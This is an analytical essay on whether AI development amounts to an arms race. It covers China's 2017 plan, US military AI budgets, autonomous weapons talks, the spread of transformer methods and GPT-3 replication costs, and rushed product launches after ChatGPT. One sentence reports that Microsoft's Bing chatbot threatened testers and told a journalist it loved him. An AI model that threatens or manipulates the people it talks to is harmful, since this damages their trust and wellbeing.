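In June 2018, the governments of France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Global Partnership on AI. Its purpose was to guide the responsible adoption of AI, with respect for human rights, and to help members share research and good practice. It set no limits on AI development, so inspectors would have had nothing to check. In May 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith still found little clarity about its structure or mandate.

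By then they no longer insisted on a new organisation, because several existing ones had taken up AI. The OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries, had adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019 and opened an AI policy observatory in February 2020. But it did not include China, so it was poorly placed to settle a competition between China and the United States. UNESCO, which had a nearly worldwide membership, had begun to draft ethical standards for AI.

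### China's 2017 plan and how Washington read it

In 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The government wanted an AI industry worth $150 billion by then, according to an older version of the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence arms race*. In *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted the ambition to build "China's first-mover advantage" in AI. He put it next to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

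A government that wants a first-mover advantage plainly sees some kind of competition, but that doesn't show that it wants a military competition or is trying to build AGI. A target for the size of an industry fits a commercial race at least as well.

Many people in Washington saw the plan as the start of a contest between nations. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if regulation held back work on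 technologies such as facial recognition. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces.

Most of these people had something to gain. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, Zuckerberg was facing new regulation after a privacy scandal, and Altman was asking for money. They could still have been right about China, but their statements are poor evidence of what the Chinese government intended.

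Other American analysts were more careful. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races among many countries, rather than one between the United States and China, because AI is software with broad civilian uses. A Hoover Institution analysis of the Chinese military's interest in AI describes a security dilemma worsened by mistrust and misperception. On that view, American officials could misread the plan and still end up in a real competition, because China would respond to their actions.

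### A warning about the word "race"

In November 2017, within months of the Chinese plan, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, so the talk could do harm even if no race existed. They asked what researchers could do about this, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

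They thought the talk of a race had some basis. Companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead. In later work, Ó hÉigeartaigh has been blunter, calling the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

The trust game shows how talk alone could start a race. With the payoffs above, a government should hold back if it thinks there is a 70% chance that the other side will. If a year of alarming speeches lowers its estimate to 60%, it should race, even though the other side has done nothing new. Its rival then sees a real programme and has good reason to race as well. If American officials had believed Altman in 2017 and funded a crash programme, they might have given China a reason to start the project he described. Askell and colleagues had a similar worry about developers, and advised them to avoid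 needlessly hostile language in case it became self-fulfilling.

In a prisoner's dilemma, though, gentler language would change very little.

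## 2015 to 2026: whether military AI fits the definition

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The researchers wrote that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with these weapons. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Communications of the ACM (2015) reported more than 1,500 signatories at publication, and the number later passed 20,000.

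The signatories feared a race mainly because autonomous weapons would be cheap. A nuclear weapon needs rare and expensive material, but an armed quadcopter that picks its own targets does not, so the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce such weapons and terrorists to buy them on the black market. That is a good reason to fear a race, but also to doubt that a ban would hold, because small, cheap weapons are hard to count. The signatories were encouraged by the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which they called successful, although the Soviet Union had broken the biological one on an enormous scale.

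### The case against the phrase

Several scholars replied that military AI was not an arms race. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, Mecklin (2019) quoted the Cambridge researcher Heather Roff, who wrote that competition across whole economies as well as in warfare "is not really an arms race". She feared that describing it in military terms would lead to policies that made conflict more likely.

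Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America, argued that one country's gain in AI need not be the other's loss. In Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019), he pointed out that Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, that researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and that better cancer prediction would help patients in both. His evidence is now dated, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Interdependence also does not rule out an arms race, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other while they were building battleships.

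Scharre made the most detailed case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that its most important advantages may come from civilian uses. He compares it to the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. The comparison supports his point about civilian uses, but a government that remembers what happened to countries that industrialised late may well treat civilian AI as a matter of national security.

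Scharre also argues that military AI spending is too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or roughly 0.7% of the total. Wallace's definition of an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, and doubling AI spending would have added less than 1% to the Pentagon's budget. Including private investment would raise the figure but weaken the case for calling it an arms race, because most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

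But the 0.7% is a share of one year's budget, and Wallace's test is about growth. The figure shows that AI spending was too small to drive an arms race in 2020, but not whether one was beginning.

Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the competition was "clearly not an arms race". He estimated that AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget. He called the contest one of adoption and argued that what matters is which army first learns to use the technology well. If American companies lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months, he said, that lead means nothing to an army five or ten years behind the companies.

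### Cutting corners on testing

Scharre does accept that competition in military AI is dangerous. Armed forces that believe they are in a race may deploy AI systems before testing them properly. This risk is greater than usual with AI because machine learning can fail in unfamiliar ways and the Pentagon's methods for testing it were inadequate.

His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. No foreign rival was involved, so this kind of failure can happen without a race, but a race adds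 to the pressure.

A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent such mistakes either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

This danger doesn't depend on how much anyone spends, because a race can be just as reckless when spending is low. Scharre therefore advised governments to avoid claiming that there is an "AI arms race", because such claims might encourage other countries to take shortcuts.

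### "Speed wins"

By contrast, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the phrase "AI arms race" in the AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

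Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which would address the long delay that Scharre had described. But Hegseth also listed testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the department had to remove "blockers" to rapid use. A new board would meet every month and could waive any requirement not set by law.

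The strategy expresses nearly the attitude Scharre had warned about, though it doesn't prove that anyone has skipped a necessary test, and the board can't waive testing that Congress requires by statute. Eleven weeks earlier, Scharre had been more worried about China, whose armed forces might take greater risks because they felt behind. That worry fits the 2013 model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which weaker teams tend to take more risk. But Hegseth wanted to take more risk even though he believed the United States was ahead.

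The strategy is weaker evidence that the United States is reacting to China. In the unclassified text, Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and "the enemy", but he named no country and cited no foreign programme as a reason to change course.

### The American budget

Scharre's argument has changed most on spending. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, a 42% increase, according to an official quoted by Janes. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems. Of this, $53.6 billion is for drones and defences against them, and $46 billion for computing infrastructure.

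That is about 7% of the request, ten times the share in 2020. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2020 estimate covered only research and development, while the new one includes interceptors and leased logistics sites. But even without the whole drone programme, the new figure is $48.9 billion, almost ten times the 2020 figure. ExecutiveGov put the total request for drones and counter-drone technology at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. The budget of one Pentagon office for autonomous warfare would rise from $225 million to $54.6 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

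Congress may not provide the money. All of the $102.5 billion belongs to a one-time package of $350 billion, which Congress would have to pass separately through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A 42% increase implies that the 2026 total was about $1,021 billion, so growth depends heavily on what happens to the package:

| Outcome for 2027 | Total | Growth before inflation |
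|---|---|---|
| Congress funds the whole request | $1,450 billion | 42% |
| It funds everything except the $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy | $1,347.5 billion | 32% |
| It funds only the regular budget | $1,100 billion | 8% |

If prices rise by 3%, growth in the last case is between 4 and 5% after inflation, which Wallace considered normal. (The 2026 total already included some one-time money, so this growth starts from a high base.)

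In late October 2026 the package was in doubt, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Spending on military AI could still grow quickly without it. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect funding for drones. A draft Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget and lists drones among its priorities, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill the largest annual investment of its kind in American history after inflation, but puts the defence budget at only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

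The United States' result on Scharre's numerical test would change if Congress funded the whole request, and would probably stay the same if it refused the package. AI would not be the main cause of the change, since growth would reach 32% without the AI and drone money. The request also contains $47 billion for munitions and $113 billion for the defence industry, which the department presents partly as a revival of American manufacturing. Wallace excluded growth that came from such domestic motives.

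### What is known about China

An arms race needs at least two states, and the figures for China are much less reliable. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025. Inflation in China was close to zero, so real growth was nearly as high, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. The Pentagon estimates that China's actual military spending is 40 to 90% higher than the official budget. If spending outside the official budget is growing faster than the budget itself, China could be above the threshold without outsiders being able to show it.

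China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021, based on procurement contracts from 2020, that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it. This was less than the American figure for the same year, though the two estimates used different methods. Without comparable figures from several years, nobody can measure growth or determine whether Chinese spending on military AI passes the test. The lack of data is not evidence of either restraint or a secret build-up.

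Military AI so far meets at most half of the strict definition. The United States has asked for spending growth on the scale of an arms race, but public evidence does not show that China is doing the same, or that either country's spending is mainly a response to the other's.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine comes closer to what people imagine when they hear "AI arms race". Scharre told 80,000 Hours that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines. But people steered most of them remotely, and the drones did not work together. The 2015 letter explicitly excluded remotely piloted drones from its definition, so in late 2025 drone use in Ukraine was still not the arms race its signatories had predicted.

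They were right about cost. According to Scharre, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington's classic definition of an arms race covers only peacetime build-ups, so it excludes Russia and Ukraine, which are arming for a war already under way. The two countries clearly react to each other, though. Each side jams the other's radio links, for example, which gives both a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

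The war matters to the American and Chinese case because other armed forces are copying what works. The Department of War says it is buying small attack drones in large numbers because of lessons from recent conflicts. The purchase is therefore partly a response to events on the battlefield rather than to anything China has bought. Chinese planners may still respond to the drones, and a security dilemma can begin this way.

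### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The 2015 letter was meant to speed these talks up. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, and because the parties decide by consensus, any one party can block a stronger text.

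The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, but it cannot make a treaty binding on states that stay out. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The UN secretary-general had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, but the talks have not produced one.

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It has since defined such weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. A ban on use alone would have the same weakness as the 1925 gas protocol, which let countries keep developing and stockpiling chemical weapons.

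Inspection would be difficult even if governments agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Inspectors could count drones, but a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. To check whether a drone was autonomous, they would have to examine its software, which could show them how to defeat the drone.

Armed forces also have reasons for restraint, however, because officers generally want weapons that work and that they can control. Scharre thinks competition could push them to give up that control anyway. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. If both sides would rather keep people in charge and would give this up only for fear of being too slow, they are in a trust game, and reassurance could help. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic.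 In 2021 he suggested more modest steps, such as adopting codes of conduct and telling rivals how one tests one's systems without sharing every technical detail. These steps could make each side less afraid that the other is skipping its tests, though they would not limit how many weapons anyone builds.

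## 2017 to 2022: how transformer methods spread, and whether that made competition inevitable

The competition for frontier AI grew out of civilian research, most of it public. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. By September 2022 at least eleven companies and research groups, three of them Chinese, had used it to train models on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. If such a powerful method could spread that fast, perhaps no agreement could have stopped many developers from competing.

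### The transformer and the scaling laws

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a developer with many processors can't put them all to work on the same sentence at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this limit with a network that relates all the words to one another in a single step. For each word the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It scores how well the word's query matches the key of every word in the text, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

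Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and the softmax function makes each word's weights add up to 1. A network that writes text uses only the words so far. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) can do in parallel.

Vaswani and his co-authors trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, and it beat every earlier system at translating English into German. The greater benefit was that developers could now train much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29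 times as much to reach a better one. The paper extrapolates that the gap was about 77 times at the amounts of compute used for notable models in 2017. That last figure is uncertain because the models tested were tiny. But if the pattern holds, the transformer was a public method that most helped developers who already had the most compute.

Developers then learned how much they could expect from a larger model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a team mostly from OpenAI, measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve as a model gets more parameters (the numbers it learns in training), more data or more compute. For a model with N parameters and enough data and training, the loss is

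L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

where Nc is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The number and width of the layers made little difference, and the curve showed no sign of flattening at the largest sizes they tried. A developer who believed this could estimate what a bigger budget would buy before spending it.

OpenAI acted on it. GPT-2, its 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion. By the formula, that increase should lower the loss by about 30%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as GPT-2's with "relatively straightforward scaling up". GPT-3 could do many tasks, such as translation or simple arithmetic, when given only a few examples in its instructions.

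### The argument from diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of methods, models and know-how from those who developed them to others. The argument that it made competition inevitable has three premises:

1. The method was public.
2. It was cheap to copy.
3. Its value was obvious.

If all of these were true, many developers would probably have competed, and a company or government that held back would only have left more room for the others.

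The best evidence on the premises comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of nine language models for Rethink Priorities. Seven of them, including GPT-3, met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which roughly means that a model learned to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations and uses all its parameters for every word. Cottier drew on public documents and on interviews or correspondence with about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. For each model, he estimated when its developers finished it and what it cost, and examined what had slowed them down or sped them up.

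In December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, Google's sister company DeepMind, in London, finished a better model called Gopher. Meta was the first to copy GPT-3 deliberately and share the result with outsiders, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

The two figures measure different things, and both need qualifying. DeepMind kept Gopher private until December 2021, so for a year few of its rivals can have known that anyone had overtaken OpenAI. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) then reported that Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where they could be compared. Meta offered the weights (trained parameters) of its copy, the largest OPT model, only to researchers who applied (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Cottier thinks that hundreds to thousands of people could have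 got them.

### What developers published

The 2017 paper described the transformer in enough detail for a competent team to rebuild it. OpenAI was more careful with GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. In February 2019 the company released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November.

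Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found minimal evidence of misuse in those nine months. They also report that a student at the Technical University of Munich and students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to release his version after talking to other researchers, while the Brown students released theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and her co-authors conceded that secrecy no longer offered much protection, because OpenAI had already described the smaller model and motivated people could work out the rest.

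Staged release won supporters anyway. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a model, so that developers could not shut out critical auditors. But staged release works only if the model doesn't leak early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first let people use it online.

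Staged release was also a policy against misuse, since spammers need a finished model. It did little to hold back rival companies with their own computers, because they could learn from OpenAI's papers how to build a model and that it was worth building.

The companies did hold some work back. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights but let customers use the model over the internet. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to put off wide access to powerful models. He thinks the delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, though he didn't estimate how much. An OpenAI employee told another researcher that a delay of a few months didn't really count.

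When developers did publish, they disclosed the model's design, training method and settings in all nine of Cottier's cases. Others would otherwise have had to find the settings by trial and error. Cottier estimates that knowing them saves about 8% of the compute needed to copy a model, with a 90% interval of 1 to 20%. Zhang and colleagues mostly adopted GPT-3's settings for OPT, to reduce the risk that training would become unstable.

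Developers published their code and data less often, but this mainly hurt weaker groups. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of public code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, by two months.

### What it cost to copy GPT-3

GPT-3 was cheap to copy for a large company or a government, but not for most others. Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals for the costs, are:

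| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

All the compute for GPT-3 cost about 1% of the Pentagon's 2020 budget for AI research and development. Yet Cottier is 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory publicly built such a model on its own within two years. EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 and got free computing from a cloud company, but the model it finished in early 2022 had only 20 billion parameters.

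Access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. Money could partly make up for a lack of skill. Cottier estimates that a team with $2 million for compute would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have managed, because they could pay for more failed attempts.

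Meta's experience shows why the expertise was needed. Over two months of training, hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart manually at least 35 times. The loss also spiked repeatedly, and each time they had to return to an earlier saved version and continue with gentler settings. They published their logbook, so the next team could learn from it.

Better chips were the main reason the cost fell so much between GPT-3 and OPT. Nvidia's A100, which Meta used, is up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Cottier calculates that a developer who followed the corrected scaling laws could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute.

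But by the time Meta released its copy in May 2022, GPT-3 was no longer the leading model. A month earlier, Google had announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was clearly better. A developer that waits two years can copy the leader's old model cheaply, but to compete at the frontier it has to pay the full price of a new one. So the premise that the method was cheap to copy is a better reason to expect many followers than many leaders.

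### Who saw that scaling would pay

The weakest of the three premises is that the method's value was obvious. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI announced it. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size.

Google had invented the transformer, and it still needed an estimated 18 months after the GPT-3 paper to produce a better model. DeepMind was quicker because it had already begun. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that work on larger language models started soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". (Methods evidently spread through hiring as well as through papers.)

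The insight was already public. In December 2017, two years before OpenAI's scaling laws, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). Using about 50 years' worth of GPU time, they showed that error falls along a predictable curve as training data grows, in language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image recognition. They also concluded that it was important to keep scaling up computation. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) examined how to predict a network's error from both its size and the amount of data.

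Baidu announced its own model on the scale of GPT-3 in December 2021, four years after its researchers' paper and a year and a half after GPT-3. One reason for the four-year gap may be that people can't tell from a curve of falling error what a model will be able to do. GPT-3 demonstrated its abilities directly, and Cottier ranks publicity about them as the most important thing that sped up later models, ahead of donated compute and free software.

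Still, other companies also saw some value in size. Brown and colleagues list a series of ever larger transformers from OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. The other three companies would probably have reached GPT-3's size eventually, so the question is how long they would have taken.

### What secrecy would have delayed

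Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, it would have been about six months before another developer either discovered the scaling laws or built a model with GPT-3's capabilities. His 90% interval is 1 to 18 months.

If this is right, OpenAI could have delayed the competition by keeping quiet, but not prevented it. Even 18 months is short for diplomacy. The INF Treaty was signed seven years after talks began, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have not produced a treaty.

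A delay could still have been useful if somebody had a plan for it. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that some participants expected the leading developers to have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. Most participants agreed that the leaders should use their position to set norms for the field. DeepMind finished its own large language model, Gopher, two months after the meeting.

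Secrecy would also have required hiding models, not just papers. Interest in GPT-3 took off after OpenAI opened the model to users and people began to post examples of what it could do. OpenAI couldn't easily have earned money from the model while hiding it.

Secrecy also keeps developers from knowing what their rivals are doing. Before OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly could not find out how attempts to replicate the model were going. Solaiman and colleagues therefore called for better communication between laboratories, since the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. In a trust game, such communication could prevent a race that neither side wants. But a laboratory could also learn that a rival is close behind, which can make the leader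 skimp on safety in the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

The six-month estimate is weak evidence. Cottier warns that many of his conclusions rest on logical arguments and intuition, that his figures often span an order of magnitude, and that all his cases come from one narrow field. For example, his estimates of how early GPT-3 came vary widely. It was 25 months early by the average trend in training compute but only 2 months early by the upper edge of that trend, and a remark by one researcher suggested 12. He weighted these to get 11 months, but the estimates differ too much for their average to show whether GPT-3 was almost due or two years early.

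The estimate also leaves out the transformer itself. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If Google had kept it secret and nobody had reinvented it, the secrecy might have delayed other developers by about that long. The delay might have been longer at large scales if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But somebody might well have reinvented it, because many recurrent networks already used attention, and Vaswani and colleagues name three other recent designs meant to reduce step-by-step computation.

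### The early Chinese models

Chinese developers followed quickly, although some of their early models were less impressive than their size suggested. PanGu-alpha, released in 2021, came from Huawei, Peking University, a start-up and the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. It had about 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3.

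In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but used only some of them for any one word. Rae and colleagues point out that models of this type can reach trillions of parameters with fairly modest amounts of compute. Anyone who judged a model's power by its parameter count would have concluded that China was ahead.

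More capable models came soon afterwards. The Chinese company Inspur announced Yuan 1.0 in October 2021, 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Judging by the compute used to train it, Yuan 1.0 was probably about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English. Google also took about 17 months to surpass GPT-3, though its model was much better. In August 2022, Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI announced GLM-130B, a model that works in Chinese and English. The two trained it on 768 Nvidia A100 chips. Later that year, the United States restricted Nvidia's sales of these chips to China. Cottier thinks GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3.

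The Chinese state supported several of these projects. For example, Peng Cheng Laboratory also supplied computing for Baidu's model. But government support doesn't make a project part of an arms race. French state agencies gave about $3 million worth of computing to BLOOM, a model that an international group of researchers built so that anyone could study it.

### Having the means to race and choosing to

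The spread of transformer methods explains well why so many developers could compete, but not why they or their governments would treat one another as rivals. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, announced models of about GPT-3's size in 2021, though neither country was in a contest for power with the United States. Since companies in friendly countries followed OpenAI about as fast as companies in China did, we can infer little about China's aims from the speed of the Chinese response.

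Some of the most capable developers also held back models they had built. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it at the time. A former Google engineer told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason, and that managers were genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. DeepMind withheld Gopher for most of 2021. Both companies went on building more capable models, so they showed restraint in releasing AI but not in developing it. Even this limited restraint shows that the argument from diffusion needs the further premise that developers who are able to race will do so.

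There were also fewer developers able to race than the word "diffusion" suggests. Cottier's survey found 13 GPT-3-like models by September 2022, all of which were trained on large clusters of expensive chips. Using a finished model was far cheaper. Someone with a copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 in computing. An agreement to limit training would therefore have had to cover perhaps a dozen organisations at that time, while one limiting the use of models already released would have had to cover thousands of people.

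## 2022 to 2026: how racing became company and government policy

Two races began within eight weeks of each other in the autumn of 2022. On 7 October the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and on 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot. The two races were largely separate at first. Officials wrote the chip rules before the public had seen ChatGPT, and Google feared that ChatGPT would hurt its search business. Companies and politicians only later began to speak of a single race against China.

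### The companies after ChatGPT

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", since people might use chatbots instead of searching, and search advertising earned most of Google's money. Google already had a comparable model, LaMDA, which it had kept from the public. On 6 February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

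Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Within ten days, the chatbot had threatened some testers and told a journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft had capped conversations at five questions.

Messages written inside the companies are better evidence of haste than these mistakes, because careful companies also release faulty products. In April 2023 The New York Times quoted an email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. Bloomberg reported the same month that a Google employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. It also reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled her own team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed the risks on to senior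 leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

These companies did roughly what teams do in the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, giving up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. The stakes were far lower than in the model, though, and the companies suffered mostly embarrassment.

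None of this involved China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who warned about the word "race" in 2017, argues in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

### The chip export controls

Developers train frontier AI on thousands of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs and Taiwanese factories make. The U.S. export rules of October 2022 barred unlicensed sales to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. They also restricted the machines needed to make advanced chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as a decisive shift from restricting particular Chinese firms to restricting the compute behind frontier AI.

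The Commerce Department's stated reasons were that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, and to abuse human rights. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The change meant that every Chinese advance now counted as an American loss, even if the United States was advancing too.

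In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had already called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that several of the people who shaped the 2022 rules had worked together at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) or at the White House science office. Some of them came from the small field that had predicted a dangerous race. Jason Matheny, for example, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also published *Racing to the Precipice*.

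After ChatGPT, senior officials became more concerned about AGI itself. According to Transformer, the idea spread among them that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever reached it first a decisive strategic advantage. Axios reporters recalled in January 2025 that Biden's top officials had said bluntly in private that they wanted to keep China from reaching it first.

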